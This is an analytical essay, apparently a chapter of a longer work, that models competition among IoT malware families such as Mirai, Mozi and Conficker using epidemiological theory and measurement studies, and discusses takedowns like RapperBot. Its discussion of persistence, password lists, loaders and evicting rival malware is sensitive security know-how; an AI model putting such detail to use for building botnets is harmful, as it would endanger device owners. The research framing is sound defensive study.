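Some malware for cameras, routers and similar devices survives reboots. Hide 'n Seek, which appeared in 2018, was an early example. Mozi, first seen in 2019, was built from the source code of Mirai, Qbot (also called Gafgyt) and IoT Reaper, according to The Hacker News (2023). It infected devices through weak passwords and unpatched vulnerabilities. Like Hajime, it had no central control server.

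Dark Reading's *Somebody Just Killed the Mozi Botnet* cites IBM security researchers who attributed 90% of the world's botnet traffic to Mozi from late 2019 to mid-2020. That growth is much faster than B's invasion in the example above, but traffic is a poor measure of how many devices are infected. Noroozian and colleagues report that Kaspersky still ranked Mirai first in 2019, with 21% of infected devices of this kind. Mozi also got into devices in different ways from Mirai, so its rise does not isolate the effect of persistence.

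The Chinese security company Qihoo 360 helped the authorities arrest Mozi's developers in 2021, when it estimated that the botnet had over 1.5 million infected devices, according to OODA Loop. Mozi went on infecting thousands of new devices every day until August 2023. At the loss rates in the formula above, a botnet that depended on its operator's loader would have almost disappeared within two weeks. Mozi's continued spread is decent evidence that malware of this kind can sustain itself for about two years without its developers, unless someone else was quietly supplying it.

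Mozi later shrank, as far as the counts can be compared. The Slovak security company ESET tracked more than 200,000 different Mozi bots in 2023, of which about 13,300 were active on 7 August. Qihoo 360's figure of 1.5 million seems to include every device seen over a long period, so the fall looks larger than it was.

Mozi's activity then collapsed in India on 8 August and in China on 16 August, and the total fell to about 3,500 that month. On 27 September, ESET's researchers found the cause, which was a control message somebody had sent that made the bots download and install an update. The update removed most of their functions but left the program on the devices, still able to survive a reboot.

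ESET's *Infamous IoT botnet Mozi taken down via a kill switch* (2023) names two possible senders of the kill switch: Mozi's original creator, or the Chinese police, perhaps with the creator's cooperation. OODA Loop's summary says ESET judged that the police probably forced the developers to send it, which goes further than ESET's own announcement. Either way, no rival drove Mozi out, so its collapse is not evidence of how well its code competed. Mozi could survive reboots, but that did not protect it from someone who could send it updates.

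### Conficker's long decline

Conficker is a Windows worm that appeared in November 2008 and spread through a security hole that Microsoft had just patched. A third of all Windows machines still lacked the patch in January 2009. An update to the worm at the end of December 2008 had added two more ways to spread, through USB sticks and through shared folders with weak passwords. *Post-Mortem of a Zombie* (Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten, 2015) describes how Conficker stayed on a machine by switching off Windows updates and common antivirus programs and blocking access to security websites.

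Each machine infected with Conficker tried 250 newly generated web addresses a day to get instructions, and the operators needed to register only one of them to reach it. Microsoft, antivirus companies, domain registries and academics formed the Conficker Working Group to register or block all the addresses first. The group missed some twice in March 2009, and the operators used them to update part of the botnet to a version that generated 50,000 addresses a day. In April the operators used the botnet to sell fake antivirus software to nearly a million people. They later abandoned it, so what happened next depended mainly on the worm and the owners of the infected machines.

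The group's servers logged the machines that contacted them for instructions. Asghari and colleagues used the logs from February 2009 to September 2014 to track Conficker in 62 countries. They counted IP addresses per hour because home IP addresses change, typically every 24 hours in Germany.

Almost everywhere, the number of infected machines grew fast, levelled off until around the end of 2010, and then fell steadily. In the median country it fell by 37% a year, and the declines ranged from 23% to more than 50%. At 37% a year, a botnet would halve in about a year and a half. A botnet of routers that each stay infected for 12 hours would halve in about eight hours if it stopped infecting new routers.

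Asghari and colleagues think the decline began once the worm had run out of unprotected machines, after which owners cleaned or replaced infected ones at a roughly constant rate. They seemed to do so even more slowly than people replaced machines running Windows XP. National campaigns to help owners clean their machines made no measurable difference. Patches and arrests don't explain when the decline began, since all the patches were out by early 2009 and the arrests came in 2011.

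The counts of Conficker's size use different methods, but they agree on a slow decline:

- In late October 2009 more than seven million systems had one of its three main variants, according to Senki's *Conficker Working Group*.
- About two years after the outbreak, four million addresses a day were still trying to reach its update servers. SecurityWeek took this to mean roughly two million PCs.
- After six years, Asghari and colleagues put the number at nearly a million.

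Trend Micro recorded more than 2.5 million Conficker infections in 2017, the latest worldwide figure, according to CyberScoop's *Conficker worm still spreading despite being nearly 10 years old*. At a decline of 37% a year, a million infected machines in September 2014 would have fallen to a little over 200,000 by the end of 2017. Both figures can be right, because Trend Micro counted infections over a whole year and the same machine or network can be infected repeatedly. The higher figure therefore doesn't show that Conficker had started growing again.

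Conficker persisted on machines but did not keep other malware out. In late 2014 Asghari and colleagues compared its victims with those of GameoverZeus, a newer botnet that was then a more serious threat. About 15% of the addresses infected with GameoverZeus also appeared in the Conficker logs. Shared and changing addresses distort this figure, but a day-by-day comparison gives 6%, still far more than chance would produce for two rare infections. An unpatched machine without working antivirus software is open to other malware too.

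*We Wrote an Academic Paper on Conficker in 2026* (2026) reports that old worms still turn up on the Windows computers that run factories and other critical equipment. Many of these machines are too old for current security software, and their owners cannot take them out of production. When companies first monitor such a network, they often find 10 to 70 different worms on it.

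## When one variant takes all devices and when several coexist

Some factory networks have had 10 to 70 worms at once, whereas in the example of variants A and B, the variant with the higher R0 ended up with nearly every device. Theory gives fairly exact conditions for both outcomes. The simplest case is two variants that differ only in their ability to evict.

### The smallest model with eviction

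Suppose an established variant and a newcomer have the same infection rate b and the same loss rate d. When the newcomer reaches a device that the established variant holds, it takes the device with probability e. (In the first section e was a number of devices per day. That number is e × b here.) With F again the free fraction of the pool, and I_N and I_E the fractions held by the newcomer and the established variant, their growth rates are

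r_N = bF − d + ebI_E

r_E = bF − d − ebI_N

and the newcomer's advantage is the difference:

s = eb(I_N + I_E)

An eviction hands a device from one variant to the other without changing the total, so the infected fraction settles where it would with a single variant, at 1 − d/b. Substituting this for I_N + I_E gives

s = e(b − d)

With b = 2 a day, d = 0.5 a day and e = 0.2, a quarter of the pool is free. Each infected device reaches two devices a day, of which on average 0.5 are free and 1.5 are infected. The free ones replace the day's losses. The newcomer's daily advantage, s, is a fifth of the other 1.5, or 0.3. Because the infected total stays constant during the takeover, s is also constant, and the newcomer goes from 1% to 99% of infected devices in 31 days.

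Faster turnover speeds this up. The last column below keeps R0 at 4 but shortens the average infection to 12 hours, the figure that Griffioen and Doerr measured on routers.

| Chance of eviction, e | 1% to 99% with b = 2, d = 0.5 | 1% to 99% with b = 8, d = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 31 days | 8 days |
| 0.05 | 4 months | 31 days |
| 0.01 | 20 months | 5 months |
| 0 | never | never |

With e = 0, neither variant has an advantage, and their shares stay close to where they were after the early spread. Chance shifts the shares slightly every day, but with 225,000 infected devices it would take centuries to eliminate one variant.

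Eviction can also keep two variants going together. Suppose the newcomer crashes its devices and so loses them twice as fast, with d = 1 instead of 0.5. Its R0 is then 2 against the established variant's 4, and without eviction it could not get started. With eviction, its growth rate while it is rare is

2 × 0.25 − 1 + 2e × 0.75 = 1.5e − 0.5

which is positive if e is above 1/3. If the newcomer ever held the pool alone, however, half of the devices would be free, and the other variant could return at a rate of

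2 × 0.5 − 0.5 − 2e × 0.5 = 0.5 − e

which is positive if e is below 1/2. Between those two values each variant can invade the other and neither can finish the job. At e = 0.4 they settle at 31% of the pool each. MASUTA, which held devices only briefly but kept rivals off them, is the nearest thing to such a newcomer in the record, but nobody has measured how often it evicted anything.

### Why the stronger variant usually takes everything

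The best-known theorem on this question has no eviction in it. Prakash, Beutel and colleagues, in *Winner Takes All* (2012), studied two viruses on a network of nodes, under four assumptions:

- A node that recovers can catch either virus again.
- A node infected with one virus cannot catch the other until it recovers.
- Every node can reach every other through some chain of contacts.
- All nodes behave alike, so that each virus has one infection rate and one recovery rate everywhere. They call this "fair play".

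"Winner Takes All: Competing Viruses or Ideas on Fair-Play Networks" defines a virus's strength as λβ/δ, where β is the rate at which an infected node infects each neighbour and δ is the rate at which it recovers. λ is the largest eigenvalue of the network's table of contacts, and is larger when nodes have more neighbours. If the stronger virus has a strength above 1, it survives and the other dies out. This happens even if the stronger virus is only slightly stronger or starts later, provided it gets established.

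When every node is in contact with every other, strength is the same as R0, and the stronger virus wins for the same reason that variant B displaced variant A. In one of the paper's examples, with 1,000 nodes and viruses of strength 6 and 4, the first virus leaves only 167 nodes free, while the second needs 250 free nodes to replace its losses. Both viruses depend on the same free nodes, so they cannot both be in balance.

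A newcomer's growth rate against an established rival is b₂(d₁/b₁ − d₂/b₂), which gives the 0.05 a day at which B invaded A. On an arbitrary network, the free nodes form a pattern that a single number can't describe, but a standard theorem about matrices shows that a connected pattern can also balance only one ratio of δ to β. This result depends on the third assumption.

A worm that probes random addresses can reach any exposed device from any other, so the easy case of the theorem applies to Code Red and Mirai. The theorem describes only the final state, not how long it takes to get there. If two variants are alike except that one loses 45% of its devices a day and the other 50%, then s is 0.05 a day, and the first variant takes six months to grow from 1% to 99% of the infected devices.

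Prakash and colleagues backed the theorem with simulations, including one on a map of contacts among a million people in Portland, Oregon. They also show Google search data in which Facebook replaced Myspace. This is weak support because any theory in which the better product wins would fit the data. As an example of competition, they mention virus writers who remove other viruses from a victim's disk, but their model does not include this kind of eviction. Including it changes the answer, as the example of the newcomer that crashes its devices shows.

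### Devices that can carry both

The second assumption fails whenever two programs can run on one device. *Winner Takes All* assumes that infection with one virus fully blocks the other. *Interacting viruses in networks* (2012), a follow-up led by Alex Beutel, who also co-wrote the first paper, relaxed that assumption. Its examples are Firefox and Chrome, which people can install together, and types of flu that may protect only partly against each other. It found that the weaker virus survives alongside the stronger one when competition is below a critical level and dies out when competition is above it.

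A version of this threshold is easy to derive when all devices can reach one another. Let c be the chance that a variant gets into a device its rival already holds, relative to its chance with a free one, and suppose it then runs there without disturbing the rival. If the stronger variant has settled, a fraction 1/R₁ of the pool is free, where R₁ is its R0. The weaker variant, with an R0 of R₂, can replace its losses if

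R₂ × [1/R₁ + c(1 − 1/R₁)] > 1

The value of c has to be above 0.0625 when the R0 values are 5 and 4, as with B and A, and above 0.1 when they are 6 and 4. So a fairly small leak in the lockout is enough to keep the weaker variant from disappearing.

Mirai's descendants had such a leak in port 2323. Of the infected devices, 8.9% carried several variants at once. This share is not the same as c, but it suggests that c could have been large enough to matter for variants of similar strength. However, according to Griffioen, Mirai sends only one probe in ten to port 2323, so variants spread more slowly among those devices than the formula assumes.

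The factory networks are an easier case because many of the old worms on them left open the route they had used to infect a device. If c is close to 1, the worms hardly compete, and there is no reason to expect one of them to take all the devices.

### When infection leaves lasting immunity

A different theory is needed if the first worm patches its devices, because they never return to the pool of vulnerable devices. In *Threshold effects for two pathogens spreading on a network* (2005), Newman examined when a second disease can spread through a network after an earlier one has left everyone it infected dead or immune.

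He settled this with a method from physics. One imagines tossing a biased coin for every contact in the network before the outbreak, with probability T of heads, and keeping only the contacts that come up heads. The disease will reach exactly the nodes connected to its starting point through the remaining contacts. If deleting those nodes leaves no large connected piece of the network, the second disease cannot spread widely, however contagious it is.

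Both diseases can therefore cause an epidemic only if the first is contagious enough to spread but not so contagious that it breaks up the network. In a random network with an average of three contacts per node, the first disease spreads if T is above 0.33. At T = 0.55 it infects two thirds of the nodes. The uninfected nodes then have an average of one contact each with other uninfected nodes, which is the point at which the remaining network breaks up. Newman calls this upper limit the coexistence threshold. "Coexistence" here means that each disease has its own epidemic, one after the other.

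On networks where a few nodes have a huge number of contacts, a single disease can spread however low T is. Newman found that a second disease still faces a threshold above zero, because the first tends to infect these hubs and take them out of the network. Lowering T can therefore eliminate one of two competing diseases on such a network, but never both. *Two-pathogen model with competition on clustered networks* (Mann, Smith and colleagues, 2020) found that clustering lowers the coexistence threshold on one standard type of random network and raises it on another. In a clustered network, a node's contacts are often in contact with each other.

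The coexistence threshold hardly matters for scanning worms, because they can probe any address rather than a handful of contacts, so the unpatched devices always remain connected. To spread, the second worm only needs an R0 greater than one divided by the fraction of devices left. The figure of 50 in the patching example in the section on anti-worms comes from this condition. Email worms are closer to Newman's case because they spread through address books, some of which are very long.

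Two worms that leave lasting immunity can also spread at the same time. Karrer and Newman (2011) studied that case in *Competing epidemics on complex networks* and found a transition between one disease dominating and the other dominating. Similarly, in the earlier example of a fast worm chasing a slower one with a head start, which worm ends up ahead depends on the size of the pool of vulnerable devices. Mirai fits neither model, because a reboot makes its devices vulnerable again. The model in *Winner Takes All* should apply instead, so one variant should have won.

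### Thirty-three groups and 39 variants

No variant of Mirai took all the devices. The family had 33 separate groups of control servers in 2016–17, and Griffioen and Doerr tracked 39 variants in early 2018. Infections in 2018 were very unevenly distributed. Only ten variants reached more than 2,000 devices, and JOSHO came third, behind MIORI and the original Mirai, with 12% of the infected devices.

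These counts probably overstate the number of competitors. Antonakakis and colleagues saw many of the 33 groups attack the same victims, including a router at the network company Akamai that 12 groups attacked, and they took this as a sign of a common operator. In 2018 the variants XWIFZ and AKUMA shared many of their loaders, so one operator may have run both. If so, the two were hardly competing for the device that Griffioen and Doerr use to illustrate double infection, which carried both variants for days. A single name may also cover several competitors, as 7% of the devices running "Mirai" had a modified list of addresses to avoid.

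Even so, several operators with similar code kept infecting the same kinds of devices for at least a year and a half. Either at least one assumption of the theorem did not hold for them, or one variant was still taking over.

#### Separate device pools

The fair-play assumption fails most visibly when a variant has logins that no other variant uses. AKUMA had 17 such username and password pairs. One was for a mobile router that Griffioen describes as especially popular in Japan, where AKUMA's infections were concentrated. MASUTA had only one, the factory login of an old video recorder. After adding it, MASUTA took 2,645 devices in Vietnam in one day, growing from 810 devices to 3,455.

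A variant can survive alongside a stronger rival if the share of its devices that the rival cannot open exceeds 1/R0. Suppose a variant's password list opens 100,000 devices, its R0 is 4, and the rival beats it on every device that both can open. If more than 25,000 of those devices are closed to the rival, each device the variant infects still infects more than one other on average. This protection lasts only until the rival copies the password for those devices.

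MIORI and the original Mirai were both common almost everywhere, so private passwords do not explain how they coexisted. But their success varied by network. MIORI dominated one large network, AS4134, where the other variants had only a few percent each. At the provider where MIORI's infections lasted under two hours on average, JOSHO's lasted longer. A variant that crashes one make of router but runs well on another has a different R0 in networks that use different routers, so a different variant can win in each. Botnet operators seem to have encouraged these differences, since Griffioen and Doerr saw devices infected with the same variant try different password lists in different networks.

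If each variant has devices on which it does best, it should grow more slowly when it is large, because fewer of those devices are left to infect. In the 2018 data, size and growth were negatively correlated, as expected, for all 11 botnets that Griffioen and Doerr list, from −0.06 for MASUTA to −0.66 for a small variant called OBJPRN. I think this is weak evidence, because any count that fluctuates around an average tends to fall after an unusually high value.

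#### Loaders and reboots

In the theorem, a virus that has died out cannot return, because only infected nodes infect others. With a loader, the operator can add devices even after the variant has died out. If a stronger variant makes a weaker one shrink by 5% a day while the weaker one's operator adds 1,000 devices a day from a list, the formula for loader-fed botnets gives the weaker variant a steady size of 20,000 devices. It has lost the competition in the theorem's sense, but it is still a successful botnet by device count.

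An operator can recover lost devices quickly by using a list of their working passwords. The list also gives the operator something like a private pool of already captured devices. This would explain why, according to Griffioen, variants usually kept the majority of a network once they had a foothold in it.

Reboots make competition harsher by opening devices to reinfection several times a week, so on their own they do not protect the weaker variant. They help variants coexist only in combination with an operator's list, because the list determines which variant gets the device back.

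#### Lack of time

Six weeks of observation may have been too short to see one variant take over. A variant needs an s of at least 0.22 a day to go from 1% to 99% in that time. Differences in persistence like those discussed above would take months to produce that change, and rivals kept changing in the meantime. Antonakakis and colleagues found 48 new password lists between 2 November 2016 and 28 February 2017, or one every two and a half days. At that rate, about a dozen new lists would appear during a takeover that lasted a month.

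Lack of time is a weaker explanation for why no variant took over by evicting the others. With 12-hour infections and an R0 of 4, a newcomer that evicted its rivals on only one visit in 20 would have taken over the pool within a month, and Griffioen and Doerr would have seen it. Either no large variant had even that much advantage, which is plausible because they had all inherited the same kill routine, or R0 was much lower than 4. If R0 is close to 1, b − d is close to zero and most devices in the pool are uninfected, so a newcomer has few rivals to evict.

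Loaders and separate pools of devices are the best-supported explanations for coexistence. Device counts cannot distinguish them, because both let a losing variant level off at a modest size. A loader outage can distinguish them, because a variant with its own pool would persist, while one that depended on the loader would dwindle away within days or weeks.

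## Where new variants come from and which ones succeed

In the winter of 2016–17, operators of Mirai variants introduced a new password list every two or three days. All of those lists descended from the one in the source code that Mirai's authors published in autumn 2016, and Mirai itself descended from earlier malware.

### From Gafgyt to Mirai

Mirai's ancestor goes by several names, including Gafgyt, Bashlite and Qbot, although some researchers treat Bashlite and Qbot as separate variants of Gafgyt. *Tracking the IoT Botnet's Bloodline* (Jeon, Kim and Lim, 2025) dates its first appearance to August 2014, two years before Mirai. Antonakakis and colleagues call Mirai an evolution of Gafgyt with a longer password list and a faster scanner. Mirai's scanner keeps no record of the addresses it has probed and deals only with the devices that answer, so each request carries the target's address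 as its sequence number. Researchers used this to count the botnet.

It is harder to tell whether Mirai's authors reused Gafgyt's code or only its approach. *The Tangled Genealogy of IoT Malware* (Cozzi, Vervier and colleagues, 2020) compared 93,652 samples of malware for cameras, routers and similar devices, uploaded to VirusTotal between January 2015 and August 2018. It found 115 functions (self-contained blocks of code) common to Gafgyt and Mirai. But nearly all the samples date from after Mirai's release, when malware authors were copying code between the two families in both directions.

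Mirai changed quickly during August and September 2016. Its developers made it close ports and kill rival malware, and they added passwords for more kinds of device. In mid-September they switched its control servers from fixed internet addresses to domain names, so they could move a server without losing the botnet. Around the same time they made each copy delete its own file and disguise its name.

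The loader gave every newly infected device the latest file, so these improvements did not have to outcompete the older versions. As devices restarted, the old copies would have disappeared within days or weeks even if the new ones spread no better.

### What the release changed

On 30 September 2016, a user called Anna-senpai posted Mirai's source code on Hackforums, a site for hackers. According to *Mirai and Its Heirs*, an article by the internet-scanning company Censys, the user was one of three men behind Mirai. Two of them had founded a firm that sold Minecraft servers protection against attacks and launched such attacks itself to win business. All three later pleaded guilty to computer crimes.

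After Mirai's source code was released, anyone could change it and run their own botnet. The released code had a list of 46 different passwords, and the 48 lists that Antonakakis and colleagues extracted from their samples had 371 different passwords between them. Developers also changed the list of addresses that Mirai avoids, and one variant stopped avoiding US Department of Defense addresses. Another briefly generated its own server names, as Conficker had done. By November, some developers were compressing their files to make them harder to analyse.

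Only 363 of the samples that Cozzi and colleagues studied appeared before October 2016. By 2018, about 7,800 new ones appeared every month. Some of that growth reflects more honeypots catching more malware. Half of the samples belonged to Gafgyt. *Mirai Beyond the Aftermath* (Joven, 2018) puts Mirai at about 3% of such samples in 2016, 49% in 2017 and 31% in 2018. The number of Mirai samples still rose by about half in 2018, because the total more than doubled.

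Publishing code does not by itself produce a large family. Joven lists four code releases before Mirai's: Hydra in 2008, Aidra in 2012, and Wifatch and Gafgyt in 2014. Gafgyt and Mirai together make up 86% of the samples in Cozzi and colleagues' collection, whereas Lightaidra, a version of Aidra, accounts for 360 samples, or 0.4%. Their collection starts in 2015, so it would miss any earlier burst of Aidra variants.

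### Copying instead of mutation

Cozzi and colleagues grouped samples into candidate variants by the functions each contained. They then confirmed some variants by matching them to source code leaked online.

| Family | Samples | Candidate variants | Confirmed variants | Average time over which new samples of a variant appeared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gafgyt | 46,844 | 1,428 | 140 | 283 days |
| Mirai | 33,480 | 386 | 57 | 103 days |
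| Tsunami | 3,364 | 210 | 27 | 422 days |

About half of all samples matched leaked code in part, but only 740 matched it completely. Most authors evidently started from someone else's program and modified it. The changes include different stored settings, attack methods and password lists, and *Tracking Mirai variants* (2018) describes how to use these differences to tell Mirai's descendants apart.

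Malware authors also take code from other families. Capsaicin, a variant of Tsunami, and Angels, a variant of Gafgyt, both use Mirai's routine for picking random addresses. Remaiten combines code from Tsunami and Gafgyt. Such programs have two parents, so their ancestry does not form a tree. *Malware Lineage in the Wild* (2017) reconstructed the descent of ten older families and found the same pattern in three of them, including the email worm Klez. In three others, each version had developed from the one before.

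The largest recent family tree of malware, in *MalTree* (Amalan, Smaragdakis and Viering, 2026), arranges 103,883 samples with methods that biologists use to infer the descent of species. As a test, Amalan and colleagues checked whether samples closer to a shared ancestor had also reached VirusTotal earlier. The two orders agreed 87% of the time, compared with about 50% expected by chance. *MalTree* distinguishes direct forks of Mirai from botnets that borrowed parts of it and from lines that developed in parallel, and it names Okiru, MooBot and RapperBot among Mirai's relatives. But it also lists Bashlite as a descendant of Mirai, although Bashlite is two years older. Resemblance alone cannot show which of two similar programs came first, and a tree gives each program only one parent, even if it borrowed code from several.

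A random mutation arises in one copy and can become common only if that copy's descendants outnumber the rest. A feature of a worm or botnet can become common even if the original program's descendants do not, because rival programmers can add it to their own programs, much as bacteria can pass a gene to one another.

The first variant with a new feature gains share only until its rivals copy the feature. A variant with a selection coefficient of s = 0.2 a day would need 46 days to go from 1% to 99% of the devices. Suppose its rivals copy the feature after 14 days, which reduces s to zero. By then the variant's odds have risen by a factor of e^(0.2 × 14), or about 16, so its share has grown from 1% to 14%, where it stays. If the rivals need 30 days, its share reaches 80%. In both cases all the malware ends up with the feature, but no variant has displaced the others.

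Password lists are the easiest feature to copy, but identical lists are weak evidence of copying. Mirai's list covered most of Gafgyt's, and its developers could have taken those logins from Gafgyt or looked up the same factory passwords themselves. After the release of Mirai's source code, variants shared most of their logins because they had inherited them. Some logins, such as 17 of AKUMA's, appeared in only one variant.

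#### The botnets that copied Kimwolf

An author can also copy a method without copying any code. According to Censys, the BotenaGo family follows Mirai's approach but shares none of its source code. The clearest recent case is Kimwolf's method of reaching Android TV boxes through residential proxy services. According to Krebs on Security, several newer botnets were effectively using the same method within eleven weeks of Synthient's report on it. The US Justice Department says the JackSkid botnet also looked for devices inside home networks.

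Kimwolf was thus largely alone in using this route for three to five months, depending on which account of its start is right. Its imitators arrived when the route was already closing. Krebs on Security (2026) reported in February that most of the vulnerable proxy providers had fixed the weakness by early January. Nobody has shown how the imitators learned the method.

### Which variants grew

If new features decided which variants grew, the groups that changed their code most should have been the biggest. Antonakakis and colleagues could compare code changes with size for some of Mirai's 33 groups of control servers, which they call clusters and number. Size is again measured by lookups at one American internet provider.

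| Cluster | Rank by lookups | Highest number of lookups in a day | Changes to the code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1 | 61,440 | None seen |
| 1 (the original botnet) | 2 | 58,335 | Those of August and September 2016 |
| 2 | 3 | 36,378 | Router attacks, generated server names, fewer addresses avoided |
| 13 | 4 | 9,657 | None listed |
| 7 | 5 | 9,467 | Router attacks |
| 23 | 19 | Not given | Several new passwords, added very rapidly |

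The first five are ranked by their busiest day, while cluster 23 is ranked by lookups over time. Cluster 23 had one of the six largest collections of server names, so neither new passwords nor its many server names made it large. Cluster 2 did add features, but its lookups had peaked before the router attacks began.

These cases show that new features don't guarantee growth. But six of 33 clusters are too few to show that features make no difference on average, and the top five were included because they were big.

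The number of lookups is also a poor measure of a botnet's size. On 21 September 2016, the United States was not among the ten countries with the most Mirai infections, so it must have had fewer than the 7,164 in Argentina, which ranked tenth. Yet a single American provider later recorded 61,440 lookups in a day for cluster 6 alone. Even allowing for turnover during the day, each device must have looked up its server several times. A device that keeps losing contact with its server may look it up more often, so a botnet with unreliable servers could appear larger than it is. And if cluster 23's new passwords opened cameras sold mainly in Asia or South America, an American provider would have seen little of the gain.

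If cluster 6 really was the largest, its unchanged code may have been good enough. The released program already had a fast scanner, a long password list and a routine for killing rivals, and extra passwords help only with devices that the original list cannot open. Cluster 6 also started early and had overtaken the original botnet by mid-October. In 2018 larger Mirai botnets recovered lost devices sooner, so an early lead may have sustained itself. A faster loader would have had the same effect. Botnet size may also have affected how much the code changed, since the operator of a small botnet has more reason to keep changing the code than the operator of a large one.

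Some changes clearly did help variants spread, such as the router attack of November 2016 and the extra login that got MASUTA its devices in Vietnam. Both gave access to devices that most other variants could not enter. A new password for devices that rivals already hold helps much less, particularly where the rivals have blocked further access. Griffioen reports "a surprising lack of sophistication and evolution of adversaries" in his thesis, which covers other attackers besides Mirai's operators. This may be because the released code was good enough for most of them.

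Cozzi and colleagues found that Mirai's variants lasted 103 days on average and Tsunami's 422. This difference is only weak evidence that fast-changing families produce short-lived variants, because many of Mirai's variants first appeared in 2018 and the collection ends that August, which cuts their measured durations short. A variant may also disappear because its own author replaced it.

### Code, operator or infrastructure

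The months after the release come close to an experiment because many operators started with the same program within weeks of one another. Cluster 6's busiest day still had more than six times as many lookups as cluster 7's. The shared code cannot explain this difference, so it must come from the operators' later changes to the code, from their servers, timing and skill, or from measurement errors.

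An operator's servers can also have a lineage. *Devils in the Clouds* (2022) sorts the loaders that attack devices through Telnet into eight families and draws a tree of their descent. When a new operator copies a loader, its speed passes from one botnet to the next. This complicates Endler's distinction, which treats a fast loader as shared environment and not as an inherited trait. Selection could then act on whole botnets, with their servers as inherited traits, but it would be slow and depend heavily on chance because there are only dozens of botnets and each lasts for months or years.

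Developers can copy source code into new variants even when the malware built from it does not copy itself. Jeon and colleagues traced Rebirth Reborn, a Gafgyt variant they found in January 2025, through an earlier Rebirth to two 2018 versions of a botnet called Demon. Someone along the way had removed the routine that spread the malware from device to device, so Rebirth Reborn has an R0 of zero by definition. They think the developer wanted to infect only chosen targets, or perhaps lacked the skill to maintain the routine. They say the botnet had infected more than a million devices, but they don't explain how they got that count.

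Its line survived because people sold and reused the code. The developer, known as Self-Rep-NeTiS, reportedly sold all the code around 2022, and Rebirth Reborn reappeared in late 2024, perhaps under a new operator. Forums and chat channels also distribute guides to setting up control servers and lists of vulnerable devices, so a beginner can get much of what is needed to run a botnet along with the program. This kind of copying depends on whether buyers want the code, and they may care more about its attack methods than about how well it spreads. The developer kept changing those methods from version to version.

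#### Attacks between operators

Operators also compete by attacking each other's servers. Antonakakis and colleagues sorted the 484 control-server addresses into 93 groups by the attack commands the servers issued. These groups are different from the 33 clusters. Mirai botnets attacked at least one server in 26 of the groups. They attacked one server 106 times, on orders from nine of the 33 clusters.

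Antonakakis and colleagues interpret such attacks as a sign of competing operators, which is probably right in general. But the server that received the 106 attacks belonged to cluster 2, which was also one of the nine attackers. Either the cluster's operator was testing the botnet on his own server, or the cluster had more than one operator.

A long flood that kept a rival's report server or loader offline could shrink its botnet, because infected devices would still find victims but could not pass them on for infection. If infections lasted only as long as those on routers in 2018, the botnet would halve about every eight hours. Nobody has published a measurement of a botnet shrinking this way. A rival who quickly restored the server or moved it to another address would lose few devices. Better code would help only if it made the botnet harder to cut off.

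#### The dispute over Aisuru

Seizing a rival's control server would be even more effective, because the attacker would gain its devices without having to reinfect them. This may have happened to Aisuru, the botnet Kimwolf descends from. Krebs on Security (2026) reported on 8 January that a Brazilian man called Forky admitted to helping market Aisuru when it began in late 2024. He denied any part in its record-breaking attacks in the second half of 2025, saying that rivals had taken over the botnet by then. He named two people who he said controlled both Aisuru and Kimwolf.

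The same article reports evidence from XLab that one group deployed both botnets. XLab had suspected this since October because the two programs shared changes to their code, and on 8 December it saw a single internet address distributing both. But in other reporting on XLab's work that month, Krebs on Security concluded that a different group appeared to run Aisuru, so the site's accounts conflict. TechNadu's *4 Major Botnets Dismantled*, published after the police action in March, still links Forky to Aisuru's management.

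XLab's evidence is about who ran the botnets in late 2025, so it doesn't show whether Aisuru had changed hands earlier, as Forky says. If rivals took Aisuru from its first operators and then built Kimwolf, one group would still have been distributing both by December. Forky has an obvious motive for claiming a takeover, and no independent evidence of one has appeared.

Kimwolf's operators seem to have tried to take over another botnet, Badbox 2.0. In January 2026 they shared a screenshot that, according to Krebs on Security (2026), indicated they had broken into its control panel. If they had used the panel to take over Badbox's devices, a count of infections by malware family would still have listed those devices under Badbox.

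## What happens to infected devices after a takedown

Police can also take over a botnet's control servers, usually by seizing them from hosting companies with a court order. This stops commands to the botnet but leaves the infected devices unchanged, with the same factory passwords and unpatched flaws.

Malware like Mirai keeps blocking rivals until the device restarts, and the operator's loader normally reinfects it soon afterwards. If police have seized the loader as well, the first other botnet to find the device infects it. With the 12-hour infections that Griffioen and Doerr measured on routers, 99% of a botnet's devices would lose the infection within two and a half days.

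Ecologists call the equivalent process competitive release, in which removing a dominant competitor lets others expand. The textbook example is Joseph Connell's 1961 study of two barnacle species on a Scottish shore. The smaller species lived only high on the rocks, but when Connell removed the larger one from the lower rocks, the smaller one survived there too. Cancer researchers use the same term when a drug kills a tumour's sensitive cells, giving resistant cells room to grow.

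After a takedown, the infected devices may go to the botnet's next strongest competitor, as in Connell's experiment, where removing one barnacle species let another survive in its place. Takedowns may instead favour botnets that are hard for police and security companies to remove, as a cancer drug favours resistant tumour cells. Those botnets may be smaller and quieter.

### Who gets a freed device

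Suppose several botnets can enter a freed device and each would lock out the others. If botnet i has Iᵢ devices and each infects others at rate bᵢ, the chance that it arrives first is

bᵢIᵢ ÷ (the sum of bI over all the remaining botnets)

Botnets with identical code therefore divide the freed devices in proportion to their size. All of them grow, but their relative sizes stay the same.

A takedown changes those shares if the surviving variants differ. It raises F, the free fraction of the pool, so the speed of spreading matters more. For the fast variant A and the persistent variant B in the section on reboots, A's advantage is s = 3F − 0.8 a day. With a fifth of the pool free, A declines relative to B at a rate of 0.2 a day. If a takedown raised the free fraction to a half, A would at first gain on B at a rate of 0.7 a day. Once the free fraction fell below 27%, B would gain on A again.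 A takedown should thus help fast spreaders at first and persistent ones later.

In the best-known early takedown, in November 2008, network providers disconnected McColo, a Californian hosting company that housed the control servers of several large spam botnets, including Srizbi and Rustock. Worldwide spam fell by more than half almost immediately, but returned to near its old level by the following spring. Srizbi never regained its place, while Rustock's operators moved their servers and Rustock became one of the biggest sources of spam. But spam volume, like the email counts for Netsky, doesn't show whether Rustock took over Srizbi's computers or infected others.

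### RapperBot and Aisuru

RapperBot was a botnet of video recorders and home routers that its operators allegedly rented out for attacks on websites. Its attacks date back to at least 2021, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office, District of Alaska, in *Oregon man charged with administering “Rapper Bot” DDoS-for-hire Botnet* (2025). On 6 August 2025 investigators searched the alleged administrator's home, ended the botnet's ability to attack and took administrative control of it. Their industry partners reported no RapperBot attacks afterwards. The announcement doesn't mention cleaning up the infected devices.

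*The FBI Destroyed an Internet Weapon, but Criminals Picked Up the Pieces* (McMillan, 2025), a Wall Street Journal report of 15 September, is the usual account of what came next. It says the takedown freed "as many as 95,000 devices" and that Aisuru seized more than a quarter of them. That share comes from Damian Menscher, a Google engineer, who described a scramble to take over the machines "as fast as possible".

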